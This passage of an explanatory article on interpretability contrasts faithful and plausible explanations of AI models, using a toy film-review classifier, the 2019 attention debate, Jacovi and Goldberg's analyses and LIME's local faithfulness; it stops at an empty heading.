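# Faithfulness and plausibility in explanations of AI models

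## What does it mean to explain a model's decision?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, such as rejecting a loan application or classifying a film review as positive. It may be a sentence of English, a set of scores for the words of the input, or a diagram of the model's inner workings. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, produce and test these explanations. They judge them mainly by two standards, either of which an explanation can meet without the other. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model produced its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

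### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Software first turns the input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum, often setting negative sums to zero. It passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the steps with different weights. The last layer's output represents the answer, such as the probability that a review is favourable.

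A training program sets the network's weights. It runs the network on example after example, measures how wrong each answer is and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers design this procedure but not the specific behaviour it produces, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the resulting network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

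The weights are not hidden from the developers, who can print every one of them. In a very small model that even helps. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier on sentences from film reviews. It counts the words in a sentence, multiplies each count $x_w$ by a weight $\theta_w$ for that word, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

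$$P(\text{favourable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_w \theta_w x_w}}$$

Each weight here belongs to one word. A large positive weight on "masterpiece" means that the word pushes the verdict towards "favourable" in every sentence. A weight deep inside a modern language model instead links one intermediate number to another, and its effect depends on the input and on the weights around it. There are billions of such weights. A full printout would record the model exactly but wouldn't show a reader why this review got this verdict. Developers can't read the reason from the weights either. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it did not understand how models do most of the things they do.

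Researchers therefore also study activations. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position (roughly, one word of the text) while processing an input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. A *feature* is a direction in those activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the computation, such as "this is about Texas".

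A pattern in a model's activations may have no effect on its output, so researchers test for one with an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change an input or an internal state and observe the output. Deleting a word from a sentence is the simplest kind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports interventions on the internal states of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. In one test, described in the news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the researchers replaced the values that represented "antonym" with values that represented "synonym" and gave the model the prompt "the opposite of small is". The model produced "little" instead of "large". This is the change to expect if the values have their supposed meanings, and it is good evidence that the model was using them.

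### The forms that explanations take

Six forms come up again and again in the literature.

- A *feature attribution* is a score for each part of the input, stating how much that part contributed to the output. For a favourable verdict on a review, it might give "wonderful" 0.6 and "film" 0.02. One way to get the scores is to delete each word in turn and record how far the output moves. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, lists several others, including methods that use the gradient of the output, meaning its sensitivity to small changes in the numbers that encode each word.
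- A *rationale* consists of the words of an input that a person or a machine marks as the reason for a decision. Sun's example is a fact-checking model that has to judge a claim about the Rodney King riots, with "Rodney", "California" and "USA" highlighted.
- A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that someone trains to imitate another one and offers as its explanation. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input.
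- A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A chatbot that has just called a review favourable might add: "The reviewer praises the acting."
- A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph in which Claude 3.5 Haiku first arrives at "Texas" and then combines it with "say a capital" to get "Austin".
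- An *English label* is a short description of what a neuron (a single unit of the network) or a feature responds to, for example "words of praise". People can write such labels, and so can other models: OpenAI has used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, report.

All six can serve as *post-hoc explanations*, meaning explanations produced after training for a model that was not built to be readable. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) contrasts post-hoc explanation with building a readable model from the start, such as one with so few non-zero weights that a person can go through them all.

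### Four explanations of one verdict

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most later work follows this wording, though the definition of faithfulness is loose. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) accepts it as the best available, but quotes a survey's complaint that the field has no consistent formal definition. Some researchers use a different definition. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do.

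A toy model illustrates the distinction. It gives a film review 3 points for the word "Spielberg", 1 for "wonderful", minus 2 for "dull" and zero for all other words. It classifies the review as favourable if the total is above zero.

The numbers are invented, but real classifiers behave this way. In Wang and Culotta's classifier, "spielberg" was among the words with a large positive weight. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so his name often appears in positive reviews even though it isn't praise. Wang and Culotta call such a link spurious, in contrast to the genuine link between "wonderful" and a positive review. To tell the two kinds apart, they looked for sentences with similar contexts but different words. They matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are favourable, so the name makes no difference to the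 true label. Larger models also learn spurious links. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined RoBERTa, a neural language model, and found that after training on reviews it represented "Spielberg" similarly to words that express approval.

Now take the review "Spielberg's film is wonderful". The toy model gives it 3 + 1 = 4 points and calls it favourable. Here are four explanations of that verdict:

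| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The name Spielberg added 3 points and 'wonderful' added 1. His films usually get good reviews, so the name is a fair hint." | "Three of the four points came from the name Spielberg. The verdict would have been favourable even if the review had called the film dull." |
| **Not faithful** | "All the points came from 'wonderful', which is plainly praise. The director's name counted for nothing." | "The review is favourable because it contains the word 'is'." |

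Both explanations in the top row give the arithmetic correctly, so both are faithful. The one on the left adds a fact about film reviews that makes the arithmetic sound reasonable. The one on the right adds a fact about the model, which gives "Spielberg's film is dull" 3 − 2 = 1 point and passes it. Most readers will not believe that a competent system would do that.

Deleting the name lowers the model's score from 4 to 1, while deleting "wonderful" lowers it only to 3. The review stays favourable after either deletion, so someone who looked only at the verdict would miss this difference. Deleting "is" changes nothing, as expected. The explanation that credits "wonderful" alone is therefore false of this model, but it convinces because a person would explain their own judgement of the review that way.

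The shorter explanation "The review is favourable because the reviewer calls the film wonderful" is harder to classify. It mentions a real contribution of 1 point but omits a contribution of 3 points. Whether to call it unfaithful or only less faithful depends on whether faithfulness comes in degrees.

Plausibility depends on the reader. An engineer who has debugged word-counting classifiers would believe the sentence about the dull film at once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical diagnosis, where technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind them. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader, because the name added 3 points no matter who reads the explanation.

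Older papers use other terms for these ideas. "Persuasiveness" usually means plausibility. Murdoch and colleagues use "descriptive accuracy" to mean roughly faithfulness. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) uses "fidelity" in roughly the same sense, with "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms.

Fidelity now more often has a narrower sense, which Jacovi and Goldberg also record. It is how often an explanation that can make predictions gives the same output as the model it explains. Suppose a surrogate for the toy model looks only at "wonderful" and "dull", and is tested on four reviews. One calls a film wonderful, one calls a film dull, and the other two are the same reviews with Spielberg's name added. The surrogate agrees with the model on every review except "Spielberg's film is dull", so its fidelity is 75%, even though it leaves out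 the heaviest weight in the model.

### Correctness, readability and usefulness

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the model mistakenly classifies the review "Spielberg's film is dull" as favourable. "The name added 3 and 'dull' took away 2" is a faithful explanation of that mistake. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, accordingly separates decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues similarly distinguish errors in how a model represents the world from errors in how an explanation represents the model.

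People also make the reverse mistake of taking a good argument for the answer as a faithful account of the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, in which the correct argument for solving a task is independent of how a given model solves it. The praise in "wonderful" is an excellent reason to call the review favourable, but it was not the toy model's main reason. A high test score doesn't show that a model uses the correct argument either. Wang and Culotta note that spurious links often do no harm to accuracy, because the test data contain the same links as the training data. The toy model's reliance on "Spielberg" would start to cause errors when Spielberg makes a bad film.

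Readability is closer to plausibility, and some definitions merge them. Sun describes a plausible explanation as one that appears coherent and understandable, and Yang and colleagues mention persuasiveness and understandability together. But a readable explanation can still be implausible, like the one about the word "is", which no one believes even though anyone can read it. Making an explanation more readable can also make it less faithful. Herman gives the example of a 40-level decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) that imitates a complex model. Cutting everything below level 10 makes the tree short enough to follow, but it also removes questions that helped the tree match the model. Phillips and colleagues see the same trade-off between a detailed account that only experts can use and a brief one that leaves things out.

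An explanation's usefulness depends on what someone wants to do with it. Murdoch and colleagues call this property relevancy, and observe that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need something different from the same genomics model. A faithful explanation may not be useful if it is too technical for the person who has to decide.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that explains each output with a heat map, which colours the input's words by their supposed importance. The system colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the maps with content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. Yet none of the maps reflects how the model reached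 its output.

Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The heat maps suggest that this rule is slightly too broad. A user who takes an attractive map as a sign that the answer is probably right does well, but an engineer who trusted the map and tried to repair the model by changing how it handles the coloured words would be working on the wrong words.

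## Why judge faithfulness separately from plausibility?

Researchers often test explanations on people by asking which explanation they prefer or measuring whether an explanation helps them with a task. In a 2017 position paper, Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which report what a model does, from persuasive ones, which suit the people who read them, and warned that such tests can reward explanations for being persuasive rather than descriptive.

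Herman worried about developers optimising explanations for human scores. People's preferences may partly depend on how human minds work, including biases they don't notice, and a developer who keeps whatever scores best will build those biases into the explanations. For example, the toy model gives a review 3 points for "Spielberg" and 1 for "wonderful". Readers who expect praise to decide a review will prefer the explanation that mentions only "wonderful", so the developer will discard the true one. Herman withdrew the paper in 2019, unhappy with its writing and presentation, but Jacovi and Goldberg still cite it for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

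### Is attention an explanation?

Two papers of 2019 disagreed about a popular kind of heat map, and part of the disagreement was about which standard the map had to meet. Many text classifiers of the time had three parts. An encoder turned the text into vectors $h_t$, one for each word position $t$. An attention module gave each position a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. A final layer then classified the weighted average:

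$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Researchers coloured the words by their weights and presented the result as a picture of which words mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention is a faithful explanation, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both expectations on classification, question answering and inference tasks. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, which processes a text in both directions, so the vector at each position can carry information about the whole text.

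Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with scores from deleting each word. On newsgroup posts, τ with gradient scores was only about 0.1. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately raised the IMDb figure for gradients to about 0.65. They suspect that agreement is lower with the BiLSTM because it mixes information from other words into the vector at each position, so a large weight on a position isn't a large weight on that word alone.

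They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For each input, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlight "waste". The search found weights that highlight "was" instead, with practically the same output, and random shuffling moved the output by a median of only 0.006. For records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

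This is good evidence that the output for the film review hardly depended on how the weights were distributed, so the weights alone don't show that "waste" was responsible. "Waste" could still have played a part, because the vector at "was" may have carried information about it. Jain and Wallace also concede that the attention module might be unlikely to produce the weights they found, and that one prediction may have several good explanations.

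Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. A trained module computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace had cut it out of the network and chosen new weights separately for each input. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and the final layer reduces their vectors to one number, so it is no surprise that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention offers an explanation without having to be the only one. They ran four tests of their own, on two-way classification tasks:

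- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On a set of news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, barely moved (0.964 to 0.960). On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the two news datasets.
- They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. On the diabetes records without the diagnosis, attention already varied a lot between these models, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
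- They gave the attention weights to a small network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to copy the outputs of the original while attending to different words. On IMDb one such adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, with attention that differed from it by 0.615 on a scale that ends near 0.69. In the small network, however, the adversary's weights scored only 0.700, worse than equal weights.

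The small network's results indicate that trained attention contains information about which words are useful for the task, but they don't establish that the BiLSTM used the words that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They think neither paper undermines work aimed at plausible rationales, but anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention should be cautious.

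The dispute over attention has continued. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists many attempts to make attention more faithful or more plausible, and repeats a sensible question from other researchers: why worry about attention when methods designed to measure the importance of words already exist?

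### Why people can't grade faithfulness by looking

In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg argued that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the model in fact relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge may then accept a prediction that they would have rejected, and the defence will dispute the wrong point. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would have made the judge hesitate. They also cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too much.

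Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a classifier. The generator learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training requires the text to reflect the classifier's calculation.

Asking people to rate the explanations for faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. Raters who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from tests of faithfulness. Their argument holds for the large networks that people most want explained, but it is slightly too strong as a general claim. Anyone can check an explanation of the toy model, because its weights are on the page, and researchers can build small models with known workings to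 test explanation methods on them.

Human gold labels, the answers that annotators have marked as correct, have the same defect in a less obvious form. In HateExplain, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues describe, annotators highlight the text that justifies their own decisions, and researchers can compare a model's explanation with those highlights. For "Spielberg's film is wonderful", an annotator would surely highlight "wonderful". An explanation that credits only that word would then get full marks even though it is false of the toy model, while a correct explanation that highlights the director's name would score lower. Gold labels are even less useful when the model is wrong. The toy model classifies "Spielberg's film is dull" as favourable, but no words in the sentence justify that verdict, so an annotator would have nothing to highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a test must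 work equally well for right and wrong predictions.

Measuring whether users make better decisions is not enough either. Their invented heat map colours content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user who always follows it gets 80 right. A user who follows it only when the map colours content words, and otherwise works alone and gets half of those cases right, scores 90. Even a weaker link between the map's appearance and the model's accuracy would raise the score, so the score does not measure faithfulness.

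Jacovi and Goldberg also advise researchers to say which property they are evaluating and to apply the same tests to models that are said to be readable by design.

### Three assumptions beneath the tests

If researchers can't use human judgement to tell whether an explanation is faithful, they need another method. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they describe but don't necessarily endorse.

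The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It allows a researcher to reject an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. It also justifies using fidelity, since a surrogate whose outputs differ from the model's must reason differently. For explanations that can't make predictions themselves, researchers can use forward simulation, in which people guess the model's output from the input and the explanation.

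But two models can share every output and reason differently. Compare the toy model, which adds up points, with a second program that follows a rule:

- If the review mentions Spielberg, call it favourable and stop.
- Otherwise, call it favourable only if it contains "wonderful" and doesn't contain "dull".

The two programs always agree on reviews that use each of these words at most once. Yet "'wonderful' added 1 point" is true of the toy model and false of the rule-follower, which never checks for "wonderful" in a review that names Spielberg. A method that described both programs correctly would give different explanations, and would therefore be unfaithful under the model assumption.

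This also limits what Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary can prove. The adversary is a different network with its own weights, so if it reaches the same outputs through a different computation, its heat map and the original's could each be faithful to its own model.

The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. One test of this kind adds a constant to the whole input and checks whether the explanation changes when the decision doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg also put Jain and Wallace's experiment in this group, since it finds different explanations for nearly identical decisions on one input. Such tests are hard to apply to text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. The toy model also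 breaks the assumption. It classifies both "Spielberg's film is wonderful" and "Kevin's film is wonderful" as favourable, but three of the four points in the Spielberg review come from the name and none do in the other, so the explanations should differ even though only one word has changed.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A heat map can be faithful only if this assumption holds, and the assumption also supports erasure tests. In these tests, a researcher deletes the words that the map ranks highest and expects the decision to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked words and expects it to stay the same. Two common scores extend this idea. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much removing the top-ranked words changes the output, and *sufficiency* measures how well those words alone preserve the original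 output.

Words often don't contribute independently to a model's output. Imagine a classifier that gives 1 point to the phrase "not dull" and nothing to either word alone. Deleting either word removes the whole point, so scores based on deletion would credit each word with 1 point, for a total of 2 when the phrase earned only 1. However the point is split between the two words, the scores wouldn't show that the classifier gives it only when they appear together.

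The assumptions fail so easily that researchers can find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that the field should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of judging explanations as either faithful or unfaithful.

### What an intervention can settle

Sun notes that nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers judge faithfulness using proxies that rest on different assumptions. A sceptic could therefore argue that calling an explanation "faithful" only replaces the user's opinion with the researcher's.

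The best reason to judge faithfulness separately from plausibility is that an explanation has consequences that an intervention can test. If someone deletes "Spielberg" and the toy model's score drops, the claim that the name had no effect on the verdict is false, however convincing a reader found it.

Interventions can distinguish even the two programs that agree on every such review, which no test of inputs and outputs on those reviews could do. While the toy model processes "Spielberg's film is wonderful", an experimenter can overwrite the 1 point stored for "wonderful" with minus 5. The total becomes 3 − 5 = −2 and the verdict flips. In the rule-follower, changing any record of "wonderful" has no effect, because the program has already stopped at the name.

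Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, apply the same reasoning to the self-explanations of language models. They define faithfulness by the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that truly were, without considering how persuasive the explanation sounds. To estimate the true influences, they have a second language model rewrite the question, changing one concept and keeping the rest realistic. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much each concept affects the answers, both for a single question and across a dataset.

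A useful check must also be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point by citing an earlier finding that some explanation methods produce the same output even after researchers randomise the model's weights. Randomising the weights destroys what the model had learned, so an explanation that stays the same can't have been describing it. A reader would still find the unchanged heat map just as convincing, which is a strong reason to judge faithfulness separately from plausibility.

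Interventions do need interpretation. Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the substituted attention weights for a similar reason. Researchers also have to decide which changes to try and how to combine the results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria can give conflicting results for the same explanation because they differ in these choices. Researchers can dispute the choices, but once they are fixed, the result depends on the model's behaviour, not on how appealing the explanation is.

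### How a faithful highlight can mislead

Later in 2020 the same two researchers found a gap in their own standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine classifiers built from two parts. A selector $m_s$ reads the whole text $x$ and highlights some words. A predictor $m_p$ sees only those words and gives the verdict:

$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

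The symbol $\odot$ means that the system hides every word the selector didn't highlight. Researchers generally accept the highlight as faithful because the predictor provably receives only the highlighted words.

That guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the selector could compute the verdict itself and encode it in the positions of the words it highlights. For instance, it could highlight the start of the text for "favourable" and the end for "unfavourable". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible in practice, they trained another classifier to predict a system's verdict from only the positions of the highlighted words. Its accuracy was 69% for one system on IMDb reviews, against 50% for random guessing, and 54% for a system whose two parts had been trained separately. The positions carry some information about the verdict, but, as Jacovi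 and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

Their other example is more troubling because the highlight looks sensible. A review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned to highlight the kinds of words people highlight. It infers "negative" from "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output to positive. The predictor did receive only "disappointed", but a reader will wrongly conclude that the system judged the film by the reviewer's disappointment.

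Jacovi and Goldberg trace the error to *social attribution*, the habit of explaining behaviour by intentions and beliefs. People do this even with animated shapes. When a translation system keeps translating "doctor" as male, users may say that it believes all doctors are men. When a system highlights part of a text to explain its decision, some readers assume that it summarised the text before deciding, and others that it decided first and then looked for evidence. The systems with a selector and a predictor guarantee neither process. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model also behaves the way readers will think it does.

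Jacovi and Goldberg reject the idea that plausibility must be reintroduced as a criterion, and the Iran example supports them, since "disappointed" is a highly plausible highlight. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem.

The example can also be read as ordinary unfaithfulness: "the predictor saw only this word" is true, but "the system decided because of this word" is false. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues make this kind of distinction in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. They treat an explanation as evidence from the model, such as attention weights, combined with an interpretation of what that evidence means. The interpretation has to be true to how the model uses the evidence, and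 interpretations in terms of beliefs and desires may be plausible without being true. This reading seems better because it keeps faithfulness as a single standard and shows which statement is false. It also gives people a limited role in testing. Researchers have to ask readers what they take a highlight to mean, then use interventions to test whether that is true of the model.

As a remedy, Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of the steps. The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then chooses a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor classifies the highlighted words alone the same way. A reader can then safely treat the highlight as evidence for a decision already made, but it may not include all the evidence. If the predictor also classifies "disappointed" alone as negative, that highlight passes the check even though it omits "Iran".

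Another procedure in the same paper could expose the missing word. To explain why a model gave one verdict rather than another, it finds the longest highlight that would have received the other verdict, and then the shortest addition that restores the actual one. Jacovi and Goldberg tried it on a business story about faulty Siemens phones that a model had classified as science and technology. Without the headline, the model chose "business", and adding only the word "Siemens" from the headline brought back the mistake. For the film review, if hiding "Iran" has the same effect as replacing it with "Hawaii", the longest highlight with a positive verdict is everything except "Iran", and adding "Iran" restores the negative verdict.

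## Is faithfulness all or nothing, and over which inputs does it hold?

Jacovi and Goldberg had another reason for measuring degrees of faithfulness, besides the weak assumptions behind existing tests. They expected no explanation method, however good, to meet a strict standard, and called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it leaves information out. There are then more possible model behaviours than explanations, and at least two behaviours must share an explanation. The shared explanation can't fit both exactly, so it will fail to match the model on some input, and a critic who finds that input can show that the explanation isn't strictly faithful.

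The argument works better against methods than against single statements. "The name Spielberg added 3 points" leaves out the point for "wonderful", but it is true of the toy model's verdict on "Spielberg's film is wonderful", and a counterexample from another input can't change that. A statement about one verdict can be simply true or false, but we need degrees of faithfulness when an explanation combines many statements or when people apply it to other inputs.

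Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to be able to call a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. They suggested two ways of grading faithfulness but left the formal definitions to others. The first is by model and task. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. The second is by region of the input space, down to a single input, so that people could rely on a method where it works even if it fails elsewhere.

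### Faithful near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) already graded faithfulness by region when they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They acknowledged that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, and asked for the weaker property of *local faithfulness*, which means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one it explains. A *globally faithful* explanation matches the model on all inputs. Global faithfulness implies local faithfulness, but not the reverse, since a feature that matters near one input may hardly matter overall.

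For an input $x$, LIME chooses the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models, such as weighted sums of words. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. LIME looks for the surrogate with the smallest total. The first term is

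$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is a variant of $x$ with some randomly chosen words deleted, and $z'$ records which words remain. The squared bracket is the surrogate's error on that variant. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between $x$ and $z$ grows, so variants close to the original count most, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. For text, $\Omega$ is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, so $K$ is a strict limit.

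For the toy model's score on "Spielberg's film is wonderful", the best surrogate with $K = 2$ gives 3 to "Spielberg" and 1 to "wonderful" and makes no error on any variant. With $K = 1$, it can keep only one word. Keeping "Spielberg" leaves the smaller error, so the shorter explanation includes the main cause but is wrong on some variants.

The surrogate may even be inexact at $x$ itself, because the objective only minimises a weighted sum of errors. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that LIME's weights often don't add up to the model's output for the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that if the model is strongly curved even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled variants and showing the estimate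 to the user.

### How large is the neighbourhood?

A small invented model shows how much depends on the choice of neighbourhood. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 > 0 \\ -x_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The explanation "raising $x_1$ raises the output" is correct wherever $x_2$ is positive, but everywhere else raising $x_1$ lowers the output. Suppose we fit a single linear summary, $a + b x_1 + c x_2$, to inputs spread evenly over the whole square. For every point where the output rises with $x_1$, there is a mirror-image point where it falls at the same rate, so the two cancel. The summary with the smallest squared error has $a = b = c = 0$. It gives $x_1$ no influence, even though the size of the output depends only on $x_1$.

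A local surrogate falls somewhere between these results. Suppose the input to explain is $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0.1$, and the surrogate is the best linear fit to points spread evenly over a square window around it. The slope $b$ is the share of points with positive $x_2$ minus the share without:

| Window extends this far each way | Points with positive $x_2$ | Slope for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1 |
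| 0.2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| the whole square | 50% | 0 |

Each row gives the best fit for its window, but someone who sees only "the influence of $x_1$ is 0.25" can't tell whether the model responds weakly to $x_1$ or strongly in opposite directions.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that this is a general problem. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and several that use gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one near an input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. They then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best available simple model makes on any input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$. In the example, the output at $x_1 = 1$ jumps from −1 to 1 as $x_2$ passes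 zero, and no linear formula can be closer than 1 to both values, so $d$ is 1. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

The theorem has limits. Its proof uses a neighbourhood built around an input where the explanation fails, and that input may be one that no user will ever enter. The theorem also allows one explanation to be right everywhere when the model is itself simple enough to belong to the family of surrogates, because $d$ is then zero.

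Making the neighbourhood smaller does not solve this problem. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) points out that a perfect fit is trivial when the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point, because a surrogate that always returns the model's output at that point matches it exactly.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this worry by defining when an explanation is informative. Suppose a person knows only that the model belongs to some large set of functions. Learning the model's prediction at one input rules out every function that predicts something else there, and learning the explanation as well may rule out more. The explanation is informative if the functions that remain after learning both form a less complex set than those that remain after learning the prediction alone.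 Complexity here is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

By this definition, the slope at a point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Such a function can bend arbitrarily sharply right beside that point, so even a correct slope doesn't help predict the model's output at other inputs. The slope becomes informative if the developer also guarantees that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a stated region.

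Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, developed a way to state the region. They count a surrogate $g$ as faithful at a point $x$ if $|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$, where the user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm looks for a large box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the surrogate is faithful over at least 99% of the volume, with 99% confidence. In the example, the explanation would become "raising $x_1$ raises the output, as long as $x_2$ stays above about zero", which a person can apply and check.

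Finding the largest such box among $D$ features can take on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ runs of the model, about 155 million for 30 features, so the algorithm returns a large box that may not be the largest. The 99% also refers to volume, regardless of where real cases lie. If many applicants for a loan fall in the remaining 1%, the guarantee will mislead all of them.

### What an average hides

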